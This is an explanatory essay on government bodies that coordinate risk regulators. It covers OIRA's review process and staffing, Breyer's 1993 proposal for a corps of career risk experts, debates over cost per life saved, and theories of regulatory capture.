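# Central Coordinating Bodies of Expert Officials Across Risk Regulators: Design, Capture and Speed

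## What central coordinating bodies do and how to judge them

A central coordinating body is a small unit of government that reviews, aligns or directs the work of several regulators without replacing them. Governments create such bodies because they usually divide the control of danger among many risk regulators, which are public agencies that set or enforce rules to reduce a danger to health, safety, the environment, finance or rights. Each regulator works under its own statutes, with its own specialists and its own view of how much risk is acceptable. The best-measured central body is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House unit that reviews US agencies' significant draft rules. Others include councils of financial regulators, a British forum of digital regulators and the European Union's AI Office.

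### Why governments divide the work, and what goes wrong

In *Reforming Risk Regulation*, the economist Roger Noll (1996) identifies four features of the risks that governments regulate: the harm could be severe, nature or other people impose it, the people exposed to it cannot detect it without unreasonable effort, and deciding how to respond takes knowledge that most citizens lack. Elected politicians know little more than their voters, so they delegate regulation to experts.

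That explains why a government needs regulators, but not why it has so many. The average US law delegates power to almost three executive agencies, according to a 2016 count by Farhang and Yaver cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, by the law professors Freeman and Rossi (2012), gives several likely reasons. Each committee of Congress wants a share of any new program for the agency it oversees, and members can then take credit for successes and blame other agencies for failures. Sometimes lawmakers split power as a compromise. When setting car emission standards, for example, they may find the environmental agency too strict and the transport agency too lenient with established carmakers, so they give the job to both, hoping for a result in between. Often the split is an accident, because successive Congresses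 add new powers to old ones without ever voting on the overall arrangement. The agencies, committees and groups that benefit then defend what they have.

A hypothetical garden robot that finds weeds with a camera and sprays them illustrates the problems of dividing regulation among agencies. The chemicals regulator approves the liquid, the product-safety regulator approves the machine, and the privacy regulator oversees the camera. The first two both require the company to test the tank for leaks, but by different methods, so it pays for two tests to learn the same thing. The product-safety regulator tells it to keep a year of video in case of accidents, while the privacy regulator tells it to delete video within a day, and no design can comply with both. Nobody checks the software that has to distinguish a weed from a toddler's bare foot. The regulators also differ in strictness. The chemicals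 regulator requires a nozzle that costs \$20 million and prevents one death, while the product-safety regulator declines to require a battery guard that costs \$1 million and would prevent five. The nozzle costs \$20 million per life saved, and the battery guard would cost \$200,000.

Noll separates the problem of prioritization (which risks to tackle) from the problem of consistency (how hard to tackle them). He attributes both more to politics than to carelessness. Politicians cannot judge the science, so they write procedures that let the outcome depend on which group has mobilized. For example, they assign the burden of proof differently for different risks. The US Food and Drug Administration must show that a natural toxin in food is hazardous before limiting it, but a drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The same agency applies both rules,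 which suggests that merging agencies would not by itself cure inconsistency.

*Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025) uses the full text of the Federal Register, the US government's daily gazette, to measure the extent to which several federal agencies oversee the same issue. Firms facing more fragmentation had higher costs and lower productivity, profitability and growth, and small firms were more likely to leave their industry. Duplication explained some of this harm, and inconsistency between agencies explained more. These findings cover only the effects on firms, not any benefit to the public from having several agencies oversee an issue.

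Dividing responsibility among agencies may have benefits. Freeman and Rossi point out that if the agency in charge of offshore drilling neglects its duties, a Coast Guard inspection might still catch the unsafe rig. Separate agencies also keep separate expertise, and they compete. For these reasons, Freeman and Rossi prefer coordination to consolidation in most cases. Much coordination needs no central body, because agencies can consult each other, sign agreements or write joint rules. These tools work best where the agencies already see the need to coordinate and disagree little. Where conflict is high, Freeman and Rossi expect that somebody outside the agencies will have to push them to coordinate.

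### The design choices

The first design choice is where to place the body. A body next to the head of government can draw on that person's power to overrule ministers, but it also takes on their politics. A body inside a ministry gets a budget and a permanent home, but the ministry has its own mission, such as economic growth. A statutory council brings the heads of the regulators together under a law, so its powers survive a change of government, but its members still have their own agencies to defend. A forum that regulators form themselves leaves each of them independent, so no one can break a tie.

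Regulators tend to prefer the looser arrangements. The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a study for the British government, drew on interviews with staff at regulators across the country and found shared skills gaps and weak coordination. It recommended a common hub at a politically independent institution, with strong incentives to take part but no compulsion. A stronger body would have constrained the interviewees, so their preference for a voluntary one is not much evidence that it would work better.

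A coordinating body can be staffed by career officials, who stay long enough to learn how people in several agencies think. A government can form them into a cadre, a small corps chosen for its expertise to serve across agencies. Political appointees represent the government's wishes and leave when it does. Secondees, whom a company, university or agency lends for a fixed term, bring current knowledge but may be thinking about the job they will go back to. Outside experts on advisory panels are cheap and quick to assemble, but whoever picks the panel can bias it. The EU's expert group on AI ethics had four ethicists among its 52 members, according to von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila.

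The evidence on people who move between government and industry is more mixed than critics of the revolving door usually suggest. Von Knebel cites some studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, and others in which commissioners who later joined industry grew friendlier to it in their last year of office. Rules on appointment, tenure and removal can shield officials from day-to-day political pressure (political insulation), but they do not restrict where officials work next. Cooling-off periods do, but they also deter some of the people a government most wants to recruit.

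Then there is power, which runs in four steps:

- Advise. The body gives an opinion, and the regulator may ignore it in silence.
- Convene. The body brings regulators together and publishes joint work, but cannot compel anyone. This is convening power.
- Comply or explain. The regulator must follow a recommendation or give public reasons for refusing.
- Veto. The body can block a decision, send it back or direct a different one. This is binding authority.

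A body with a veto can achieve little if it acts too late. Noll considered proposals for a super-regulator that could delay or veto rules, or set the key figures in every agency's cost-benefit analysis, such as the monetary value of a reduced risk of death. He objected that it would act only after a frightened public had pushed a risk onto the agenda, so the choice of risks would remain as haphazard as before. He had more faith in funding agencies to find dangers early and publicize their findings.

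It also matters what the body looks for. In *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State*, Bagley and Revesz (2006) distinguish between harmonizing, which brings agencies into line with each other, and checking, which restrains agencies that regulate too much. A body that only checked agencies would have stopped the \$20 million nozzle but would not have considered the battery guard.

### Capture, and two opposite predictions

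Regulatory capture is the steady bending of regulation away from the public interest and toward the interests of those regulated. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) add that the industry must have intended this result and acted to bring it about, a condition many accusers skip. A rule is not captured merely because it suits an industry. Firms can also capture regulation without using it to keep out competitors. In the book's closing chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter judge that pressure to weaken or avoid rules, which they call corrosive capture, is now probably the more common kind.

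Information capture works through a regulator's dependence on the industry it regulates for data, expertise or staff. Von Knebel describes companies that overwhelm a regulator with technical material, or show it only the favorable part, knowing that it cannot check. But dependence is not always capture. Moss and Carpenter report political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that in very complex fields an honest regulator may have to rely on industry, and that the public may still do better this way than under a ban or no regulation.

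Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation of the activity, or with a complete replacement of the policy and the agency. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes the regulation worse, but the public still gains from having it. Their closing chapter defines capture as weak if *B* − *K* − *C* ≥ η and strong otherwise, where *B* is the regulation's benefits, *K* its costs, *C* the loss from capture and η the minimum net gain that makes regulating worthwhile. If benefits are \$100 million, costs are \$60 million and η is zero, capture that wastes \$30 million is weak and capture that wastes \$50 million is strong. If a regulation's benefits barely exceed its costs, even a small loss from capture could make the capture strong. They suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture rare.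 If so, abolishing the regulator is usually the wrong remedy, and a check on it may be worth having.

Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue in *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review*, published in The Regulatory Review, that a central body would be a good check on capture. A pesticide company deals with the chemicals regulator constantly, so it benefits from spending years cultivating the regulator's officials. The same company only occasionally has business with a body that handles every kind of rule, so it gains little from cultivating anyone there. The body also asks other agencies for their views, which brings in officials whom the company has never courted. Livermore and Revesz's longer treatment, *Can Executive Review Help Prevent Capture?*, adds that cost-benefit analysis follows professional standards that outsiders can inspect, so an agency that manipulates the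 numbers risks being found out.

The opposite prediction is that a central body gives lobbyists a single target. Bagley and Revesz (the same Revesz, some years earlier) argue that moving a decision up the hierarchy does not change who cares about it. Most rules are too obscure for the public to notice, and firms willing to lobby an agency will lobby its overseer just as eagerly. If the overseer also works in secret and courts cannot review its decisions, the losing side has less chance to object than it had at the agency.

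How well a central body resists capture depends largely on who is lobbying and what powers it has. Its generalist remit should protect it against a single industry with an occasional interest. That protection looks weaker against a business federation that wants lower compliance costs everywhere, because the federation has a stake in every case. Freeman and Rossi note that when several agencies each hold a veto, capturing any one of them can disable the whole enterprise. Giving the central body a veto adds one more such point. A central body that can only advise is hardly worth capturing, but it can do little to rescue a captured agency.

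Whether centralizing helps also depends on the cause of the capture. Moss and Carpenter contrast two explanations. In an economic model by Laffont and Martimort, splitting information among several regulators makes collusion with industry harder. In McCarty's account, regulators know too little, and splitting them up leaves each more dependent on industry. Pooling power at the center is therefore a risk if the problem is collusion, while pooling experts there should help if the problem is ignorance.

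### Three tests

Coherence is the degree to which regulators treat like risks alike, avoid contradictory demands and leave no gaps between their remits. Evidence of it would be changes in the rules. For example, two agencies that put very different values on a life might now use similar ones, a company might no longer be ordered both to keep and to delete the same data, or a regulator might now be responsible for a robot's software. Meetings and joint statements are weaker evidence, since regulators can sign a shared set of principles and carry on as before. Coherence doesn't guarantee good regulation, because agencies that are all equally lax can be coherent.

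The test for capture is whether the coordinating body shifts outcomes toward the regulated parties, compared with what the agencies would have done on their own. The distinction between strong and weak capture uses a different baseline, comparing captured regulation with no regulation. The useful evidence is a draft from before the body stepped in, the final text, and a record of what industry asked for in between. Even a clear shift toward industry does not prove capture, because the agency's draft may have been bad. Carpenter and Moss require three things from anyone who alleges capture: an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry, and action by the industry that was intended to produce the shift and plausibly did. Meeting logs can help establish only the third.

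Speed needs two measures. The first is the time from a credible warning to a binding act, meaning a rule, order or ban that the regulator can enforce. The second is the time that the central body itself adds. A body can do well on one and badly on the other. Freeman and Rossi argue that coordination takes time at the start but may save more later by preventing fights between agencies over incompatible rules, so a body that adds three months of review could still bring the final act forward by a year. Conversely, a body that adds no delay may be doing nothing while a warning goes unanswered.

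There is little proof of cause and effect on any of the three tests. Central bodies are few, and no country runs its regulators with and without one at the same time. Governments also tend to create them after something has gone wrong, when matters might have improved anyway, so simple before-and-after comparisons are unreliable. Much of the work is confidential, and Freeman and Rossi observe that even formal agreements between agencies often go unpublished. Capture is also hard to identify because, as Noll argued elsewhere in a passage Carpenter and Moss quote, every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Moss and Carpenter still broadly accept Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 verdict that empirical evidence on the causes and consequences of capture is scarce. Most existing measurements come from the White House office, which serves a president and reviews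 rules one at a time, so they apply only loosely to a council or a voluntary forum.

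## Breyer's 1993 proposal for a corps of career risk experts

The best-known argument for giving a coordinating body its own corps of career experts is *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) by Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge in Boston and from 1994 a justice of the US Supreme Court. Breyer praised most of what the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did, but he objected to how regulators handled small risks, such as traces of a chemical that might cause cancer. He thought they were spending enormous sums on these risks for very little safety while missing cheaper ways to save lives.

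### Three faults

One fault Breyer identified was tunnel vision, in which an agency pursues its mission so single-mindedly that it tries to remove the last 10 percent of a risk, whatever the cost. His main example was a case from his own court that a D.C. Bar essay identifies as *United States v. Ottati & Goss*. The government had spent ten years forcing companies to clean up a toxic waste dump in southern New Hampshire. The last company to hold out objected to paying \$9.3 million to incinerate soil that contained small amounts of industrial chemicals. Incineration would have raised the number of days a year on which children could safely eat a little of the dirt from 70 to 245, at about \$53,000 for each extra day. But the site was a swamp where no children played and nobody seemed likely to build. Todd Zubler (1994) points out in a book note for the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology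 that more than half of the volatile chemicals would have evaporated by 2000 anyway.

The example is less absurd than it sounds. In a review also titled *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, Victor Flatt notes that all children swallow some soil from their hands and food. Southern New Hampshire is fairly densely populated, swamps attract children, and a child who likes a spot goes back whenever the weather allows, which in New England is closer to 245 days a year than to 70. Flatt concedes that the money may have been badly spent at this site, but says Breyer never explained why children would stay away.

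The book also has cases that do not depend on guesses about children, such as the EPA's attempt to ban a wide range of asbestos products. By the agency's own estimate, the ban would have cost about \$200 million to save seven or eight lives over 13 years, or roughly \$27 million per life. In *Risk Regulations and Its Hazards*, a review of the book, Stephen Williams (1995), another appeals judge, repeats Breyer's comparison that more than twice as many people would die from swallowing toothpicks in that time.

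The next fault Breyer identified was random agenda selection, meaning that publicity and politics decide which risks get attention. In 1990 the EPA's Science Advisory Board compared the public's ranking of risks with that of experts. The public put industrial pollution of waterways near the top and cared little about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. The experts ranked the two in the opposite order. No federal office kept a list that ranked health and safety risks against one another.

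The remaining fault was inconsistency. Agencies used very different values for a life, and they ignored the harm that their rules caused elsewhere. The EPA expected its proposed limits on sewage sludge to save one life every five years. But the limits would have encouraged cities to burn the sludge, and the smoke would have killed two people a year, or ten over the same period.

### The circle

Breyer traced these faults to public perception, the reaction of Congress, and technical uncertainty, which reinforce one another. He thought that people reason sensibly from the facts they have, but that vivid stories reach them more easily than statistics. The United States had about 26,000 waste dumps, and roughly half of all places will always have above-average cancer rates. Many towns will therefore have both a dump and a high cancer rate by coincidence, and a few stories about such towns can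 persuade the public that the dumps caused the cancer. Breyer had little hope that better communication would change this.

Congress then responds to the alarm, as Breyer thought a legislature should. But it writes one law at a time, in committees that each consider their own subject the most urgent. Some laws contain "hammers", which ban an activity outright if the EPA misses a deadline for regulating it. EPA officials also learn that members of Congress are far more likely to attack them at hearings for leniency than for strictness.

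Technical uncertainty makes all this worse. Regulators usually have to infer human risk from animals given huge doses. Williams describes the usual method. If a dose gives cancer to 50 rats in 100, the agency assumes that a thousandth of that dose, adjusted for body size, would give cancer to 50 people in 100,000. This assumption is hard to check, and the choice of model can greatly change the estimate. Breyer cited two plausible models of aflatoxin, a poison found in peanuts and grain, whose risk estimates differed by a factor of 40,000. Agencies fill such gaps with cautious guesses, so critics can say, with some justice, that the rules rest on guesswork. The public then trusts the agencies less, and Congress demands still stricter rules.

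Since neither the public nor Congress was likely to change, Breyer looked for a way to break the circle at the regulators.

### What a saved life costs

Breyer's argument relied heavily on estimates of cost per life saved, which is a rule's yearly cost divided by the number of deaths it should prevent each year. These are statistical lives. A rule that cuts the annual risk of death by one in a million for 10 million people saves ten lives a year, though nobody can tell whose. Economists compare the cost per life saved with what people seem willing to pay for safety. If workers want an extra \$500 a year to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of dying on the job, they are valuing a statistical life at \$500 × 10,000, or \$5 million.

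Breyer's table put the cost per life saved at about \$100,000 for a rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins and \$4.2 billion for an EPA rule on hazardous waste disposal. On paper, the money needed to save one life under the waste rule could save 42,000 lives at the cabin rule's cost.

It could not do that, because once every plane has the fire protection, there is nothing more to buy, and the rule saved only about 15 lives a year. The money would have to go to other uses, and the cheapest run out first. Breyer had in mind vaccination, prenatal care and mammograms. *Building a Better Bureaucrat*, Joshua Stein's 1995 article in the magazine Regulation, reports Breyer's estimate that vaccination and screening programs might save lives for \$50,000 to \$70,000 each. Much of the \$4.2 billion was also never the government's money. Companies pay to comply with a waste rule, so if the government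 scraps the rule, they keep the money unless Congress taxes it and votes to spend it on vaccines.

Numbers of this kind go back largely to a 1986 article by John Morrall, an economist at the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In 1998 the law professor Lisa Heinzerling criticized his table in *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions*, comparing it to an urban legend that is vivid, widely repeated and only partly true.

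She found that many of the most expensive rules in the table had never taken effect. The table, reproduced as *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, lists 44 rules, 13 of them at more than \$100 million per life. The agencies had rejected eight of those 13, four were still proposals (including one on land disposal, at \$3.5 billion), and only one was final. In many cases the agency had dropped the rule because its benefits did not justify its cost. Breyer would presumably have approved of that decision, yet the table included the rejected rules as examples of the system's failure.

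Heinzerling also found that Morrall had changed the agencies' estimates, substituting lower estimates of the risk for some rules and discounting future lives by 10 percent a year for all of them. A 1978 limit on arsenic in workplaces would save 11.7 lives a year, but because cancers take decades to develop, discounting reduced that figure to about 0.35. The table lists the rule's cost as \$92.5 million per life, which implies a yearly cost of about \$32 million. Dividing that by 11.7 instead of 0.35 gives a cost of about \$2.8 million per life.

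According to Heinzerling, all but two of the 44 rules cost less than \$5 million per life saved without Morrall's adjustments. Wage studies commonly put the value of a statistical life between \$3 million and \$7 million, so most of the rules look reasonable. Even these lower figures include only prevented cancer deaths as a benefit, and leave out other illnesses and damage to nature.

Some economists still defend discounting. Kip Viscusi argues that it should work the same way between generations as within one. The usual reason is that if analysts discount costs but not lives, any life-saving program looks better if the government postpones it a year, and the same is true again the next year. But that argument doesn't settle which rate to use, and most of the dispute depends on the rate. Over 35 years, discounting at 10 percent multiplies the cost per life by 28, while discounting at 3 percent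 multiplies it by less than 3. OMB later changed the measure to net cost per year of life saved. It published these figures in a table of ten rules from 1995 to 2000, and one air-pollution rule for oil refineries had a net cost below zero.

Heinzerling herself says that neither set of numbers is simply the true one, since both depend on judgments about future lives and scientific uncertainty. Her critique weakens Breyer's charge of tunnel vision much more than his charge of inconsistency. If most rules cost less than \$5 million per life, tunnel vision was rarer than he thought. The charge of inconsistency still holds, though on a smaller scale, because even at \$2.8 million, the arsenic limit costs 28 times as much per life as the cheapest rules in the table.

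In a broad review of the economics of risk regulation, Viscusi still finds that many rules cost far too much per life saved, and he attributes this to restrictive laws. If that is right, a group of experts inside the executive branch would have limited room to improve matters, because the same laws would bind them. The D.C. Bar essay similarly argues that before Breyer's reforms could work, the country would have to settle whether cost should count at all in deciding how far to reduce environmental risk.

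### The proposed corps

Breyer wanted a new career path for civil servants. An official might, for example, spend a few years assessing chemicals at the EPA, move to the staff of a congressional committee that writes chemical laws, and then join OMB. By mid-career such people would know how several agencies judge evidence and why Congress writes laws as it does. The best of them would form a small central group. Breyer gave it five features, which the hostile newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, in *Judge Breyer's Prescription for Risk* (1994), lists from the book:

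- A mission: to build a coherent system for regulating risk, set priorities and decide where money would reduce risk most.
- Jurisdiction across agencies, so that it could, for instance, move funds from toxic waste to vaccination.
- Political insulation, to withstand pressure from the public, Congress and other political sources.
- Prestige, to attract able people.
- Authority, meaning a practical ability to get results.

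The group would declare some risks too small to regulate, consult scientists outside government, improve the models that agencies use to estimate risk, and draw up a national agenda. It would also prepare for new science. For instance, if researchers identified people whose genes made them vulnerable to a chemical, Breyer thought counseling them might work better than limiting everyone's use of it.

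Breyer left open how much power the group would have, from advising agencies to vetoing their rules. At one point he suggested that it might consider whether rules were "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", the test that courts use to strike down agency decisions. That would come close to a veto. Readers disagreed about where the group would sit. Williams describes a staff inside OMB that nudges agencies, while Harvard Law School's abstract of the book describes an independent agency. A group inside OMB would work for the president and could hardly claim to be insulated from politics.

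At a 1990 conference on presidential control, published as *Agency Autonomy and the Unitary Executive*, Breyer had already asked whether OIRA, with a staff of about forty who were mostly policy analysts, had the expertise to judge agencies' rules or the authority to change their minds. He meant the corps to supply that expertise and authority.

### The French model

Breyer looked to France's Conseil d'État as a precedent. It advises the government on draft laws and decrees and is also the country's highest administrative court. Susan Rose-Ackerman and Thomas Perroud, in *Policymaking and Public Law in France*, describe its members as career civil servants who often spend time in high government posts. For decades the Conseil chose its junior members from the top graduates of the École nationale d'administration, a highly selective school for senior officials that the government replaced in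 2022. The government also appoints some members directly from outside. Members can leave to run a public body or advise a minister and later return, which gives them the range of experience that Breyer wanted for his corps.

Rose-Ackerman and Perroud rate the French civil service highly and say that nobody can simply dismiss it as corrupt, captured or incompetent. Critics of the Conseil object that its members are civil servants judging other civil servants. In a 1974 study, Achille Mestre argued that it protected the administration by reviewing decisions lightly and defending official privileges, though other scholars disputed this. Critics also complain about *pantouflage*, the movement of senior officials into private companies. Banks and law firms pay for the contacts these officials have made across the government. Members of Breyer's corps would have had the same appeal, since an official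 who had served in three agencies, Congress and OMB would be very useful to a chemical company.

The Conseil is also an imperfect model because it judges whether government acts are lawful, not how many cancers a solvent causes or what preventing them would cost. Its standing rests on a French tradition of seeing senior officials as guardians of the general interest, whereas under American law agencies are expected to hold open hearings and give reasons to a public that doesn't automatically trust them. Breyer could copy the career path, but the public's trust in the officials came from French history. Rose-Ackerman and Perroud found the French system itself under pressure to allow more public participation, create independent agencies and publish assessments of policies' effects.

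### Experts and the public

The proposal got its roughest reception at Breyer's Supreme Court confirmation hearings in July 1994. Joseph Biden, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, called him "presumptuous and elitist" and was glad that a judge could not carry out such a policy. Ralph Nader's consumer group, Public Citizen, objected to taking health and safety decisions out of public view. The committee's official record, *Nomination of Stephen G. Breyer to Be an Associate Justice* (1995), shows that Biden's concern went beyond Breyer's book. In his opening statement, Biden criticized legal scholars who want to settle everything by economics, and pointed out that Americans spend a disproportionate amount on health care for people over 80 because they value them. Despite these objections, he called his support for Breyer enthusiastic on the last day of the hearings.

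Breyer had already answered the charge in the book. He argued that no one can follow thousands of separate decisions scattered among agencies. A single group would reduce them to a smaller number of policy choices and publish its criteria, so that Congress and the public could see what the government was doing and why. This is a good argument for coordination and openness, but a weaker one for insulating the group from politics, since voters who understand a choice and dislike it still need some way to change it. Breyer's defenders replied that the group could act only within limits set by Congress, which could always overrule it.

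The most developed criticism came from the law professors Richard Pildes and Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Reinventing the Regulatory State*. They liked the idea of moving officials between institutions and adding scientists to OIRA, but doubted Breyer's claim that the public mainly wants to save more lives rather than fewer. People also care whether a risk is voluntary, falls on one group, is especially dreaded or does irreversible damage, and a corps that counted only lives saved per dollar would treat these preferences as mistakes. By one estimate, people would pay three times as much to prevent a death from cancer as to prevent an instant death.

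Pildes and Sunstein had some evidence that the public can understand the facts about risk. The Public Agenda Foundation, a private research group, ran citizen panels on subjects such as solid waste and global warming. Participants filled in a survey, watched short, balanced videos, talked in groups of twelve and then took the survey again. Many changed their views, and on many questions they came close to the experts. The remaining disagreements usually came from different values, not misunderstanding. This counts against Breyer's pessimism about risk communication. But each panel met for three hours, and Congress responds to millions of voters who have not taken part in one.

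Pildes and Sunstein wanted agencies to keep cost-benefit analysis but to include such judgments openly, for example by adding a second stage to consider the qualities of a risk. Like the Carnegie Commission on Science, Technology, and Government, they were wary of giving the job to a single entity. The commission had considered centralizing risk assessment but rejected the idea because having many agencies preserves a healthy variety of views about risk.

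### Lobbies and prestige

Williams thought the diagnosis brilliant, but said it almost completely ignored interest groups. Breyer's vicious circle includes a frightened public, a responsive Congress and uncertain science, but leaves out companies that gain when a rule burdens their competitors and organizations that raise money from alarm. Williams asked whether "a SWAT team of technocrats" could neutralize such groups, and doubted that a president could easily find enough people with the necessary talents.

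This is a serious gap for a body that is supposed to resist capture. The insulation Breyer described was mainly against pressure from the public and politicians, and would have done little against information capture. The corps's wide remit would have given it some protection from any single industry, but an ordinary review office has the same advantage. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News made the point from the opposite political side. Breyer had cited the armed forces as an American institution that was closed to the public but kept its confidence. The newsletter replied that the military and private industry, both well supplied with experts and shielded from the public, had caused most of the chemical pollution.

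Stein, writing from a libertarian position, doubted that better officials would behave differently, because they have no market by which to judge whether a decision was worth its cost. Stein also argued that the detailed rules that produce silly results stop officials from seizing power. Breyer's answer to such doubts was that a competent and fair group would gradually earn some trust, which would give it room to do better work.

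The corps would be hard to start because Congress can legislate salaries, tenure and a career ladder but not respect. Pildes and Sunstein describe how the Department of Energy lost the confidence of people in Nevada, where it wanted to bury nuclear waste. The department responded by rearranging its organization chart and promising to manage risks better, which they thought would not easily restore trust. They also thought that a central office needed political support more than protection from politics, and they expected OIRA to achieve little without a firm signal from the president or vice president.

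### What governments tried

No president or Congress created the corps. The United States never had the career path Breyer described, nor a protected group that ranked risks across the government, nor an expert body that could move money from waste cleanup to vaccines. The closest it came was a plan OIRA announced in the mid-1990s to rotate staff through other institutions.

President Clinton's 1993 order on regulatory review kept central review of major rules and yearly plans from each agency, both of which fitted Breyer's aims. But it put the vice president in charge of the process, which is close to the opposite of political insulation. The EPA, meanwhile, moved away from ranking its work by risk. Daniel Esty, in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, reports that its administrator, Carol Browner, removed risk from the agency's list of guiding principles, reportedly at the request of environmental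 groups.

Support for Breyer's call for scientists at the center outlasted support for the rest of his plan. The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that generally favors stronger regulation, later published an essay criticizing OIRA for lacking experts in many of the sciences behind the rules it reviewed and supporting his proposal to hire them.

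## The White House regulatory review office: staff, authority and consistency between agencies

Congress created OIRA, the office that Breyer wanted to reinforce with career risk experts, in the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980. The office is inside OMB, and its main purpose at first was to reduce the number of forms that the government makes people fill in. According to a Congressional Research Service history, OMB staffed it with statisticians and with officials who had worked on regulation and on wage and price stability. A few months later, the president gave it power over agencies' rules. Because that power rests on executive orders and not on a law, any president can change or abolish it without asking Congress.

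### The orders of 1981 and 1993

In February 1981, President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 required most agencies to send OMB their proposed and final rules before publishing them. For each major rule, usually one with a yearly economic effect of at least \$100 million, the agency had to write an analysis of costs and benefits. The order did not name OIRA, but the administration gave it the job of reviewing the rules. In 1985, a second order required each agency to submit a yearly plan of its rules for OIRA's approval and left little room for rules outside the plan.

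Pildes and Sunstein report the main objections of the time. Critics said the orders moved decisions from the agencies Congress had chosen to an office that knew less and disliked regulation. They also complained that OIRA worked in secret, and that its few officials could not seriously assess so many rules and mostly slowed them down.

President Clinton answered some of these objections in Executive Order 12866, issued in September 1993, which still governs review. It replaced both Reagan orders but kept their main features, including cost-benefit analysis. OIRA would now review only "significant" rules, which Pildes and Sunstein thought might halve the number it reviewed. It also had to keep a public log of the rules under review and of its meetings with outsiders. The order loosened the standard for rules as well, from Reagan's general requirement that benefits outweigh costs to a requirement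 that they "justify" the costs, and it told agencies to consider benefits that are hard to put into money.

### One draft rule under review

In 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for evidence on whether to change the minimum and maximum levels of nutrients in infant formula. OIRA received the resulting proposed rule on October 14, 2026 (National Law Review, *FDA Proposed Rule on Infant Formula Nutrient Requirements Advances to OIRA Review*, 2026). *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025), a memo by OIRA's then acting head, sets out the steps such a draft goes through.

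Before submitting rules to OIRA, an agency lists those it is planning and says which it considers significant, but OIRA makes the final decision. A rule is significant if it may have a yearly effect of \$100 million or more, conflict with another agency's action, materially change the budget of a benefit or loan program, or raise new legal or policy questions. OIRA's docket lists the formula rule as economically significant, the category that requires a full cost-benefit analysis.

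The agency then sends OIRA a complete draft that represents the whole agency's view. A desk officer, the analyst who handles that agency's rules, circulates it to other agencies, White House policy councils and government lawyers. For a rule on infant formula, an obvious reader would be the Department of Agriculture, whose nutrition program for low-income mothers and babies pays for a large share of the formula sold in the United States. If the rule made formula more expensive, the program would cost more, and the department might ask for a longer transition. The desk officer would pass the request to the FDA, which would change the draft or defend it, and the exchange would continue until the two agreed. During review, agencies must send all comments on the draft through OIRA and may not share the draft with Congress. Clark expects this process to replace the public comments that agencies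 sometimes file on each other's proposals, which would make their disagreements harder for outsiders to see.

Meanwhile, OIRA checks the analysis. Suppose, with invented figures, that the FDA's draft would cost \$150 million a year and prevent illness worth \$200 million, a net benefit of \$50 million. A milder version would cost \$60 million and prevent illness worth \$120 million, a net benefit of \$60 million. The desk officer would ask why the FDA had not chosen the milder version, because agencies are supposed to pick the option with the largest net benefit unless a law requires something else. The FDA would also have to compare both versions with what would happen without a rule. If manufacturers were already reformulating half their products, the agency could count only the costs and benefits of changing the other half.

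Anyone outside government can ask for a meeting while the draft is under review. OIRA and agency officials listen and may ask questions, but they do not discuss their own deliberations. OIRA publishes the date, the participants and any documents they hand over.

Review can end in five ways. OIRA may clear the draft unchanged, clear it after the agency changes it, decide that the agency should not have submitted it, or send it back with a return letter giving its reasons, such as poor analysis or a conflict with the president's priorities. The agency may also withdraw the draft. Clark calls published return letters a last resort. An agency that expects one can withdraw its draft instead, so the number of return letters understates how often OIRA stops a rule.

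After clearance, the agency can correct the wording but cannot change the substance before publishing. A proposed rule then goes out for public comment, and the final version returns to OIRA for another review. The order allows up to 90 days for each review. For the formula proposal, that period would end on January 12, 2027.

OIRA's authority over rules is binding in practice, although no statute gives it a veto. Congress usually gives the decision to the head of the agency, who could in theory sign a rule that OIRA had rejected. The president's power to dismiss the agency head normally prevents this.

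### A small staff under a political head

The president appoints OIRA's administrator, and since 1986 the Senate has had to confirm the choice. Congress added that requirement after disputes with the Reagan administration over regulation. Most of the staff below the administrator are career officials, including economists, statisticians, policy analysts and a few scientists. They have included a permanent deputy administrator. The CDO Council's *Dominic Mancini*, an official biography of one deputy, describes the job as helping to coordinate the administration's regulatory policy.

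By the Congressional Research Service's count, OIRA had the equivalent of 90 full-time employees in 1981, 60 in 1989 and 43 in 2015, its lowest figure. It recovered to 55 in 2023 and an estimated 58 in 2025. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulators' Budget* (2018) shows that the staff of federal regulators grew from about 146,000 in 1981 to 280,000 in 2018. OIRA therefore had one employee for every 1,600 or so regulatory employees in 1981, and one for every 6,000 in 2018.

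Besides reviewing rules, OIRA approves the government's forms and surveys, with more than 1,000 requests under review at times, and sets policy on statistics, privacy and federal data. In 2025 it reviewed 449 rules, 98 of them economically significant, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), a yearly survey from a think tank that campaigns against regulation. The public website that lists all these reviews runs on old software that one person largely maintains, according to *reginfo-tools* (Marcum, 2026), written by a former OIRA official.

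Neomi Rao, who ran the office in 2018, thought OIRA could take on substantially more work without many more resources, though she said she would welcome the money, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. That is plausible for coordination, since other agencies do much of the reading, but less plausible for science. When Breyer complained that OIRA lacked expertise, it had a branch for statistics but none with science in its name. John Graham, who became administrator in 2001, hired a few specialists in subjects such as toxicology, epidemiology and engineering, and by 2005 OIRA had a branch for "statistical and science policy". But a handful of scientists cannot cover everything from pesticides to reactor safety. OIRA can check whether an agency considered alternatives and added up its figures correctly, but it usually depends on the agency or on scientists elsewhere in government to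 judge whether a particular chemical causes cancer.

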